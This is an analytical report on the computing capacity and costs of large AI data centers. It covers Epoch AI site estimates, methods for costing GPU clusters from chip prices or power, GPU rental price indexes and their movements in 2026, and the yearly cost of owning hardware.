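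Changing the assumed chips can change an estimate of computing capacity even when the power estimate barely moves. On 6 November, according to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing the assumed mix of chips, although its power estimate fell by only 2 MW. The estimate for Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, is also doubtful. In July Epoch AI expected the site to reach 763,000 H100e on 368 MW, but by September it had reduced this to 637,000 on the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* lists only two older TPU types, yet the estimate for the second building works out at 1.9 million H100e per gigawatt, nearly twice the average for Google's fleet. The calculation presumably assumes much newer chips there, and I expect further revisions.

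Estimating a data center's capacity from its electricity consumption gives too low a figure. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

In Epoch AI's most recent count, the database had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its estimate for the end of March was 26 percent. Adding up the listed sites in a country therefore gives a minimum for that country's computing power. The gap matters most for small clusters because the database usually includes only sites above around 100 MW, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. A government cluster of 20,000 H100s would need only 29 MW and could easily be missing.

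### The largest sites

The table ranks the largest known sites by computing power. Colossus 2's IT power is calculated from its H100e estimate, using the ratio of IT power to H100e in the site's earlier phases.

| Site and chip owner | Date of estimate | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | about 1,250 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 1 November 2026 | 824 | 1,019,000 |
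| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 19 October 2026 | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 14 June 2026 | 636 | 769,000 |
| Pryor, Oklahoma (Google) | 6 September 2026 | 368 | 637,000 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first by power in early November. It is only third by computing power because its Trainium2 chips provide less computing power per watt. Prometheus had 536,000 H100e at the end of August and was due to reach 770,000 on 30 November, which would put it level with Fairwater Atlanta.

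Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When Epoch randomly varied the sites' sizes and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which correspond to doubling times of ten and five months. Prometheus held two of the records in the series, but later revisions put it below New Carlisle on both dates. The doubling time is still about seven months, because the increase from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1.475 million in November 2026 is 3.9 doublings in just under 27 months.

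The same data, from around the start of June 2026, include projections for the rest of the year that can now be compared with later estimates.

| Site | Projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e on 21 June | 818,000 from 19 October |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million on 1 July | 1.112 million from 15 June |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | 536,000 from 31 August |
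| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 1.019 million from 1 November, partly inferred |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 on 15 November | Not among the five largest in late November |

Colossus 2 is the only clear forecasting success. Abilene's date is estimated from the pace of earlier construction, so it does little to confirm a forecast made in much the same way.

Older forecasts were also too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Assuming the usual overheads, New Carlisle passed 1 GW about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four months late. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus were still below 1 GW in their latest estimates. It is therefore safer to treat a planned opening date as the earliest likely date.

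The size of the largest data center may now grow more slowly. Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to trend when the Cedar Rapids site and Meta's Hyperion opened. The trend of 3.3-fold growth a year would put the record at about 4.9 million H100e in November 2027. But on 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 to 2.3 million, and its projection for Hyperion was 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Unless Epoch AI has missed a large site, the record will probably fall behind the trend next year.

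## What a cluster costs to buy

An analyst can estimate a cluster's capital cost from the price of its chips or from the power they need. For 100,000 H100s, the first method gives $5.1 billion and the second $5.5 billion. The first figure covers only hardware while the second includes the building, so their agreement is misleading.

### From the chip price

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a database of GPU clusters, gives the formula

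hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85.

The factor of 1.64 adds the rest of the server, 1.23 adds the network between servers, and 0.85 takes off a bulk discount of 15 percent. At $30,000 per H100, the calculation is

100,000 × $30,000 = $3.0 billion in chips

$3.0 billion × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85 ≈ $5.1 billion in hardware.

The factors come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Cottier and colleagues (2024) had estimated the ratio of server price to chip price for three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100. The ratios ranged from 1.54 to 1.69, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses their average as the server factor for every chip in its dataset. The network factor is based on an estimate that networking makes up 19 percent of the final hardware cost, since 1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23.

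All three factors multiply the chip price, so a $1,000 error in that price changes the estimate by about $1,700 per chip. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate 90 percent of the time. For the example cluster, that range is $1.7 billion to $15 billion.

### From the power

For its data center estimates, Epoch AI uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and grid connection for $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower, typically about $30 billion, because cooling and losses take up part of each gigawatt.

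At 1,453 watts of IT power per H100, the same cluster costs

100,000 × 1,453 W ≈ 145 MW

145 MW × $38 million per MW ≈ $5.5 billion.

About $3.8 billion of that is hardware and $1.7 billion is construction.

In 2025, Epoch AI gave a higher figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, but it counted only server power and left out other IT equipment. Dividing by the IT overhead of 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of total IT power. The newer figure is lower because the definition changed, so it is not evidence that prices fell.

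The construction cost is fairly well supported. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, almost the same as Epoch AI's $12 million. The $38 billion seems to come from Epoch AI's model of a typical American hyperscaler site, which is based on average construction costs and electricity drawn entirely from the grid. A site with its own gas plant, such as Meta's Prometheus, probably costs more than the model's estimate.

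### Why the results differ

For hardware alone, the chip-price method gives $5.1 billion and the power method $3.8 billion. Both appear too high compared with actual prices. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that a hyperscaler paid around $190,000 for an eight-chip H100 server in August 2025, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items. At $250,000 each, the 12,500 servers in the example cluster would cost $3.1 billion.

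The chip-price method is too high by nearly two thirds, partly because $30,000 is a 2023 price. Epoch AI's average for 2025 is $25,600, which lowers the estimate to $4.4 billion. The server factor of 1.64 is also too high for the H100. An A100 cost around $10,000, and tripling the price of the chips does not triple the price of a server's other parts. In one breakdown of its parts, an H100 server costs only 38 percent more than its chips, which lowers the estimate further to $3.7 billion.

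Double counting probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI's average chip price of $25,600 is more than the $23,750 per chip that hyperscalers paid for the whole server. The average includes smaller buyers and the more expensive H200, and Epoch AI raised it to account for Nvidia's income from complete servers. Multiplying it by a server factor therefore counts part of the server twice. Pilz and colleagues' own estimate for xAI's Colossus in March 2025 was $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. The formula gives that figure only if the chip price is about $20,000.

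The power method overstates the cost of H100 hardware by about a fifth because it uses a cost per megawatt that fits the newer GB200. Patel and Nishball put a rack of 72 GB200 chips at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. The rack needs about 150 kW of IT power, so the hardware costs $26 million per megawatt, which matches Epoch AI's figure. An H100 server with its network costs $250,000 and needs 11.6 kW, or $21.5 million per megawatt.

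The best estimate for the example cluster combines the hyperscaler's hardware price with the construction cost from the power method. This gives $4.9 billion, or $49,000 per chip.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200, counted as one chip, at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, 100,000 of them cost $3.7 billion, and the chip-price method gives $6.3 billion for the hardware. The power method gives

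100,000 × 2,090 W = 209 MW

209 MW × $38 million per MW ≈ $7.9 billion,

of which $5.4 billion is hardware. The cluster has a computing power of 253,000 H100e, so each H100e costs about $31,000. By the same method, the H100 cluster costs $55,000 per H100e. A Blackwell cluster therefore costs over 40 percent more than an H100 cluster with the same number of chips, but over 40 percent less for the same computing power.

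The table compares the power method with an estimate from quoted prices for four generations of hardware.

| Chip and date of price | Hardware cost per gigawatt of IT power | Cost per H100e, power method | Cost per H100e, quoted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, August 2025 | $21.5 billion | $55,000 | $49,000 |
| GB200, August 2025 | $26 billion | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| GB300, 2026 | $30 billion | $33,000 | $37,000 |
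| Rubin, 2026 | $34 billion | $15,000 | $18,000 |

Both cost columns include $12 million per megawatt for construction. The 2026 prices are Morgan Stanley estimates of what hyperscalers pay for a 72-chip rack, about $4 million for GB300 and $7.8 million for Rubin, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. I added $0.8 million per rack to these prices for networking and storage, based on the difference between Patel and Nishball's two GB200 prices.

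The Rubin row is the least certain. The GPU rental company Spheron quotes a preliminary Nvidia specification of 1,260 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second for a rack, or 8.8 H100e per chip, well above the six that Dean projected in 2025 from 16-bit speed. The rack's power is also approximate. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from the investor's newsletter Data Gravity, puts it at about 250 kW.

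Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for all hardware because the long-run trend in chip cost per watt is almost flat. The quoted prices suggest that chip cost per watt has been rising since the H100. If so, the power method overstates the cost of H100 clusters by about 13 percent and understates the cost of GB300 and Rubin clusters by 10 to 20 percent. These errors are small compared with the difference between generations.

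The GB300 costs more per H100e than the GB200 because buyers pay extra for memory and 4-bit speed, which H100e doesn't measure. In Epoch AI's comparison by TPP, which counts 4-bit speed, a dollar spent in late 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance with GB300s as with H100s, and 1.8 times as much with GB200s. A lab that moves from GB200s to GB300s therefore gets fewer H100e per dollar but may well get more performance in practice.

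### Rack prices and memory in 2026

Estimates of the price of a GB300 rack differ by more than a factor of two:

- The bank HSBC estimated $3 million.
- Morgan Stanley's figure for hyperscalers is about $4 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million.
- Data Gravity reviewed purchase orders in August 2026 that came to just under $5 million.
- A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gave $6 to $6.5 million.

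The purchase orders are the best evidence of what a small buyer pays because they record real transactions, although Data Gravity altered the figures slightly to protect the buyer's identity. The chips made up about $3.4 million of the price, or $47,000 each. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a lower Morgan Stanley estimate for hyperscalers of about $2.5 million per rack, which works out to $35,000 per chip. Installing the rack in an existing data center raised the small buyer's cost to about $5.7 million, excluding storage and the main network switches.

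A GB300 cluster, including its building, costs about $42,000 per H100e at the purchase-order price, compared with $37,000 for a hyperscaler. A government that orders a few dozen racks may therefore get an eighth less computing power for its money than Microsoft would.

Rubin prices have a similar spread. Tom's Hardware reported quotes of $5 to $7 million per rack from one source and a top price of $8.8 million in the headline of the same article. Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million includes about $4 million for the 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each.

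Memory is a large part of the increase. A Rubin rack contains about $2 million of memory, a quarter of the total price, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply less than $0.4 million for a GB300 rack. The Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of CPU memory, about three times as much as a GB200 rack, and at least $1 million of flash storage, of which the GB200 rack had very little. Prices have also risen. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia paid $8 per gigabyte for CPU memory in the first quarter of 2026. By the time Tom's Hardware published its article, contract prices for a cheaper type of memory had reached $12 to $16.

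Nvidia appears to be passing these costs on. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was still 74.8 percent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027. The estimate of $18,000 per H100e for Rubin may therefore soon be too low.

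### Multiplying H100e by the price of an H100

Multiplying a site's H100e by the price of an H100, say $30,000, is a popular but flawed way to estimate what the site cost. It leaves out the servers, network and building, which biases the estimate downward. It also assumes that computing power costs as much on newer chips as on an H100, which biases the estimate upward for sites that use them.

For Blackwell, the two errors nearly cancel. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s has 253,000 H100e, so the shortcut gives $7.6 billion, close to the $7.9 billion from the power method. For 100,000 H100s, only the first error applies, so the shortcut gives $3.0 billion for a cluster that costs about $4.9 billion.

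With even older chips, both errors make the result too low. A cluster of 100,000 A100s is equivalent to 32,000 H100e, so the shortcut gives a cost of just under $1 billion. At Nvidia's 2020 launch price of $199,000 for eight chips, the servers alone would have cost $2.5 billion.

For Rubin, the shortcut errs in the other direction and overstates the cost. It gives $26.5 billion for 100,000 Rubin chips, or about 880,000 H100e, while the quoted prices suggest about $16 billion including the building. If a lab had Rubin chips and a government had H100s, the shortcut would exaggerate the ratio of the lab's cost to the government's by a factor of 2.7. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a site has should use the power method instead.

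### List prices and discounts

Nvidia does not publish a list price for the H100. The A100 server may have been its last flagship AI product with a published price, and analysts infer later prices from company statements, leaks and resellers' offers. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $34,000 when it launched in 2022. In March 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000, and that September the *Financial Times* cited a SemiAnalysis figure of $20,000 to $23,000. The most direct evidence comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, though both numbers look rounded.

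Large buyers negotiate prices privately. Pilz and colleagues chose their 15 percent discount partly because figures from Citi analysts implied that Microsoft paid 33 percent less than other customers. If Microsoft and the others bought equal amounts, the average discount would be about 16 percent. But the Citi figures may be for AMD chips rather than Nvidia ones. Epoch AI cites Citi as reporting that Microsoft paid about $10,000 for AMD's MI300X, which cost others up to $15,000.

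The price gap between hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies seems smaller for Nvidia's GB200 racks. SemiAnalysis put them at $3.2 to $3.5 million each depending on the type of buyer, a difference of less than 10 percent. The GB300 figures suggest a gap of about 20 percent, but they come from different sources and possibly different months.

Governments have sometimes bought chips on better terms than any company. Pilz and colleagues cite a report implying that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States got close to 50 percent off the GPUs for its Summit supercomputer. Companies had historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the national laboratories. I doubt that a public buyer could get such a discount today, because a country that wants a few thousand chips now has much less to offer a supplier. Summit was the world's largest AI system in 2019 with 27,648 chips, whereas NVIDIA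 (2026) announced in August that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design themselves

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. Google and Amazon avoid part of this markup by designing their own chips. Google still pays Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, but Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at around 60 percent, which implies a price of 2.5 times the production cost. Google's TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. At Nvidia's margin, it would pay about $20,000.

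Amazon avoids even more of the markup, because its own subsidiary designs its Trainium chips and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less than Broadcom. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

| Chip | Estimated price to the owner | Chip price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | $14,700 |
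| Nvidia Rubin | $55,000 | $6,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | $6,100 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | $5,200 |

The Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. The Google and Amazon prices are what the two companies pay their suppliers, so their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. A lab that rents these chips pays the cloud company's margin on top of that cost, so Anthropic does not get a TPU v7 at Google's cost.

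Cheaper chips also reduce the total by less than the table suggests, since a data center needs servers, a network and a building whichever chips it uses. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts Nvidia's margin at no more than $14 billion per gigawatt and concludes that computing without Nvidia might cost up to 25 percent less over a five-year contract, for the same amount of power. The saving per H100e could be larger or smaller, depending on the chips' performance per watt.

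The power method cannot show any of these savings. Its estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site would still be $35 billion if Amazon had received its chips for free. The method gives $50,000 per H100e for New Carlisle in March 2026 and about $22,000 for Google's Pryor site in September, and the whole difference comes from the estimated watts per H100e.

New Carlisle's 700,000 H100e correspond to about 1.06 million Trainium2 chips, which would cost $4.2 billion at $4,000 each. In a GB200 system, the hardware other than the chips costs about $8 per watt of IT power. At that rate, the rest of the site's hardware would cost $7.5 billion, and construction adds $11 billion. This gives a rough corrected total of $23 billion, or $33,000 per H100e, a third less than Epoch AI's estimate.

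This correction uses a single analyst's chip price and assumes that, apart from the chips, Amazon's servers cost as much per watt as Nvidia's. It also leaves out what Amazon spends on designing Trainium. Even so, $35 billion is probably too high for New Carlisle, and is better read as the price of a site with similar power capacity filled with Nvidia hardware.

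## What the same computing power costs per hour and per year

Rental prices turn a number of chips into a yearly cost in one step:

yearly rent = H100e × price per H100e-hour × 8,760,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At $2.50 an hour, 100,000 H100s cost

100,000 × $2.50 × 8,760 ≈ $2.2 billion a year.

The same cluster costs about $4.9 billion to build, so the rent would cover the cost in a little over two years if the owner had no running costs. Each ten-cent increase in the hourly price adds $88 million to the annual rent. The price is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. In October 2026, two measures of H100 rents differed by nearly 30 percent in the same week, and the rent of a B200 had doubled in about six weeks that spring.

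### What the indexes measure

There was no widely established reference price for renting an H100 in July 2026, according to CF Benchmarks (2026), an index provider that was introducing its own. Several companies now publish competing figures that measure different things.

Ornn's index uses only completed transactions. Chowdhry (2026) reported in May, in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, that Intercontinental Exchange, which runs financial exchanges, plans to base futures contracts on the index. S&P Global's Platts division, which assesses prices for oil, gas and electricity, launched daily prices for Nvidia chips on 1 December. It publishes 16 of them, according to 吳 (2026) in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate prices for on-demand capacity (rented by the hour without a commitment)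 and interruptible capacity, which the provider can take back. Platts quotes these per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from many clouds and marketplaces, weighted towards hyperscalers over smaller providers. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also includes contract prices from a survey. It publishes a separate one-year contract price, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The data company Silicon Data tracks on-demand rents and publishes a forward curve of the on-demand prices the market expects.

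The two H100 rental measures from October differ substantially because they use different methods. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, stood at $2.74 on 16 October. The median advertised rate for 12–18 October was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The index gives more weight to large rentals, whose customers usually negotiate, while the median counts listings equally regardless of how many customers each provider has. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year would cost $2.4 billion at the index price and $3.1 billion at the median advertised rate. The index is better evidence of what users pay, but the advertised rate is closer to what a newcomer without bargaining power would find.

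The rental price of a B200 around 1 December ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour across four indexes, a gap of 35 percent. Differences in the mix of providers and the length of rentals could explain the whole gap.

The date of a quote also matters when prices move quickly. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 in April. If Ornn's index rose steadily, it passed $3.68 around the start of April, so the two sources may differ only because their prices were read on different dates.

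### The fall to 2025 and the rise in 2026

H100 rental prices fell for more than two years after the first rush to buy the chip. The table uses SemiAnalysis's price history, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | not listed | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
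| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

Smaller cloud providers led the decline in rental prices. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that new competitors cut their rates while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept theirs largely unchanged. Most observers expected prices to keep falling because Blackwell chips, which do the same work at lower cost, were arriving.

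Prices rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026 (the midpoints of the ranges above). Demand came from AI agents, especially for writing code, from image and video generation, and from wider use of open models. Supply tightened too. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters because they no longer expected the clusters to be profitable. Labs also renewed the leases on their old H100s, so few of these chips came back onto the market.

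The composite index fell by four cents between October and March, while the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent. Providers of on-demand capacity tend to keep their prices fixed for months, and in a shortage they run out, so hardly anyone can rent at the posted price. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon rents out at a variable price. That was several times the price in the B200 indexes that spring.

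Silicon Data saw the same reversal in on-demand prices. Its founder said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for all chips had fallen in 2025, but that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen by 15 to 20 percent since January 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200. B200 rents appear to have risen further in March and April, based on Ornn's figures.

### Unsold servers and falling rents

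At the start of December 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus of servers that had built up within weeks. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the second article, reports that one of these startups has chips standing idle between training runs but earns tens of millions of dollars a month, so its spare capacity is not due to a lack of customers. Faisal also reports that multi-year rents are falling.

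Brokers see surplus capacity early, but only the part they handle. Transaction data support their view that prices are falling. In *AI*, a newsletter post of 30 November, Parekh (2026) reports that the B300 had fallen 24 percent in Ornn's index since mid-October, while the H200 had fallen 16 percent and the B200 about 9 percent since early November. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It was also offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53.

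The Information was right that rents were falling, but they were falling from a very high peak. Parekh also reports that B200 rents have risen 48 percent since late August. If that figure comes from the same index, the B200 had lost less than a quarter of its autumn rise by the end of November. Even the lowest of the four December readings is nearly three times Ornn's figure for early March.

SpaceX's cut also has a narrower explanation than a general surplus. Small customers had been paying a quarter to a half more than the largest customers for the same chips, and the cut lowered their price to about what the largest customers were already paying.

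Rents will probably fall further in 2027. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which should leave more of them for everyone else. On the demand side, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) uses Silicon Data's figures to show that rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. A lab can keep paying December's rents if it gets many more tokens from each chip-hour, but otherwise it will resist paying them for long. December's rents are therefore probably a high estimate for 2027 budgets.

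### Blackwell rents per H100-equivalent

A B200 provides 2.53 H100e, so dividing its hourly rent of $6.62 to $8.92 by 2.53 gives $2.62 to $3.53 per H100e-hour. The H200 counts as one H100e, so its rent needs no conversion. The table lists rental prices from 2026. The H200 prices for March and April are derived from the price gap between the B200 and H200 that Tunguz reports.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Kind of price | Per chip-hour | Per H100e-hour |
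|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Early March | Transactions (Ornn) | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| B200 | Early March | Transactions (Ornn) | $2.31 | $0.91 |
| B200 | April | Composite (SemiAnalysis) | $3.68 | $1.45 |
| H200 | Late April | Transactions (Ornn) | $3.15 | $3.15 |
| B200 | Late April | Transactions (Ornn) | $4.95 | $1.96 |
| H100 | 16 October | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| H100 | 12–18 October | Advertised rates | $3.53 | $3.53 |
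| H200 | Late November | Market rate (Parekh) | $6.53 | $6.53 |
| B200 | Around 1 December | Range of four indexes | $6.62–8.92 | $2.62–3.53 |

In early March, renting a B200 cost less than half as much per H100e as renting an H200. In late April, the B200 was still 38 percent cheaper per H100e than the H200. By around 1 December, the B200's price range per H100e was almost the same as the H100's had been six weeks earlier, in October. Blackwell's discount per H100e over the H100 therefore seems to have mostly disappeared, though the dates don't match exactly. One likely reason is that renters now pay for memory and 4-bit speed, which AI agents depend on but H100e doesn't count.

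For budget comparisons, multiplying a Blackwell cluster's H100e by the rent of an H100 gives a reasonable estimate of the cluster's rent in December 2026. In March, the same method would have given more than twice the market rent.

The H200's $6.53 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. It is 2.4 times the H100's October rent, a large premium for more memory, so the two prices probably describe different kinds of deal. If the $6.53 should be compared with the highest B200 reading, the H200 rents for 73 percent as much as a B200, not far from the 64 percent in Ornn's April figures. If it should be compared with the lowest, the two chips rent for almost the same price, which makes little sense for a renter who can choose either.

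### The yearly cost of owning a data center

An owner pays most of the money at the start, so comparing its costs with a rent means spreading the purchase over the years in which the equipment is useful. Dividing the price by the number of years is not enough, because the money tied up in the equipment could have earned a return elsewhere. The capital recovery factor (CRF) takes account of both:

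CRF = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the life of the equipment in years. It works like a mortgage. At 9 percent over five and a half years, an owner has to recover $238 a year for every $1,000 spent, compared with $182 if the money were free.

Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Its typical hyperscaler site has one gigawatt of IT power and runs only GB200s. With the capital costs from the previous section, the calculation is

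servers and networks: $26 billion × 0.24 ≈ $6.2 billion a year

building and grid connection: $12 billion × 0.13 ≈ $1.6 billion a year

Epoch AI's total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, which leaves about $0.7 billion for running costs. Electricity takes up most of that. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 percent of its capacity on average, that cooling and losses add 14 percent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

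1 million kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion.

Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the yearly cost by only 7 percent. Expensive power handicaps a country less than the debate about energy prices might suggest, at least if the country can get the chips and the grid connection.

The remaining $0.1 billion has to cover maintenance, staff, taxes and water. That looks low, though the amount could be $0.2 billion higher because the two factors are rounded. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* allows $2.0 to $2.5 billion a year for electricity and maintenance together. If that is more accurate, Epoch AI's total is too low by about a fifth.

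A gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.21 million H100e, so

$8.5 billion ÷ (1.21 million × 8,760) ≈ $0.80 per H100e-hour,

or about $2.03 per chip-hour. This assumes that the chips are available all year. If users need them for only 70 percent of the hours, each useful H100e-hour costs $1.15.

For the cluster of 100,000 H100s, the same factors and running costs give about $1.1 billion a year, or $1.23 per H100 per hour, which is half the rent in the opening example.

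### How long the equipment lasts

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if servers and networks last only three years, and about $7 billion if they last seven. The table assumes a 9 percent return and, in the main case, a lifespan of about five and a half years, because these values reproduce both of those totals and Epoch AI's main estimate.

| Life of servers and networks | CRF | Yearly cost per gigawatt of IT power | Cost per H100e-hour |
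|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.40 | $13 billion | $1.23 |
| About 5.5 years | 0.24 | $8.5 billion | $0.80 |
| 7 years | 0.20 | $7 billion | $0.66 |

The annual cost rises by $4.5 billion if the hardware lasts two and a half years less than assumed, and falls by $1.5 billion if it lasts one and a half years longer.

Until late 2025, many financial analysts thought that the six-year useful life some cloud companies assumed in their accounts was too long. Evidence from 2026 supports the companies' assumption. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 leases at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signing for four more years, until 2028. H100s first shipped in late 2022, so the oldest of these could earn rent for over five years. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists refurbished eight-chip H100 servers at a median asking price of $246,000, or 76 percent of the price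 of a new one. Sellers may have to accept less, but the asking price is still higher than the roughly $190,000 that a hyperscaler paid for a new server in August 2025.

These rental prices reflect a shortage and could fall if it ends. Electricity for an H100 costs about ten cents an hour on Epoch AI's assumptions, so an owner would keep the chip running even if its rent fell by four fifths. The stronger reason to retire it is that newer chips would use the same power more efficiently. Where grid connections are scarce, owners may replace working chips well before they break. A service life of five to six years is still a sensible assumption for a budget comparison, and three years looks too pessimistic on the evidence so far.

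Newer hardware will also lower the value of an H100e-hour. Using the prices and power figures from the previous section, a gigawatt of GB300s costs about $9.5 billion a year to own, or $0.95 per H100e-hour. A gigawatt of Rubin chips costs over $10 billion a year, but is so much faster that an H100e-hour costs about $0.47. Once Rubin is plentiful, owners of older chips will find it hard to charge $2.50 or more for the same amount of computation.

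### One gigawatt at three prices

A lab that signs a five-year contract pays between the cost of ownership and the spot price. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* puts the yearly bill for a gigawatt at about $10 billion, or about $12 billion if the cloud company earns a profit. This gigawatt, unlike Epoch AI's, appears to include cooling and losses, because it contains about 400,000 GB200 chips, while a gigawatt of IT power supports 478,000. The contract therefore costs $12 to $14 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power.

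| Basis | Yearly cost per gigawatt of IT power | Cost per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by a hyperscaler | $8.5 billion | $0.80 |
| Five-year contract, estimate of October 2025 | $12–14 billion | $1.13–1.35 |
| Spot price, around 1 December 2026 | $28–37 billion | $2.62–3.53 |

Nobody could rent a gigawatt of chips at the spot price, because a buyer looking for 478,000 chips at once would drive the price up long before finding them all. The last row is therefore useful only for converting small amounts.

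Part of the gap between contract and spot prices is permanent. According to SemiAnalysis, a cloud company with a four- or five-year contract can borrow against it on good terms because the customer bears the risk that rents will fall. These contracts typically cover at least 50 or 100 megawatts, or tens of thousands of chips, so the provider also saves the expense of finding dozens of smaller customers. Short-term rental prices also have to cover the time when chips stand idle between customers.

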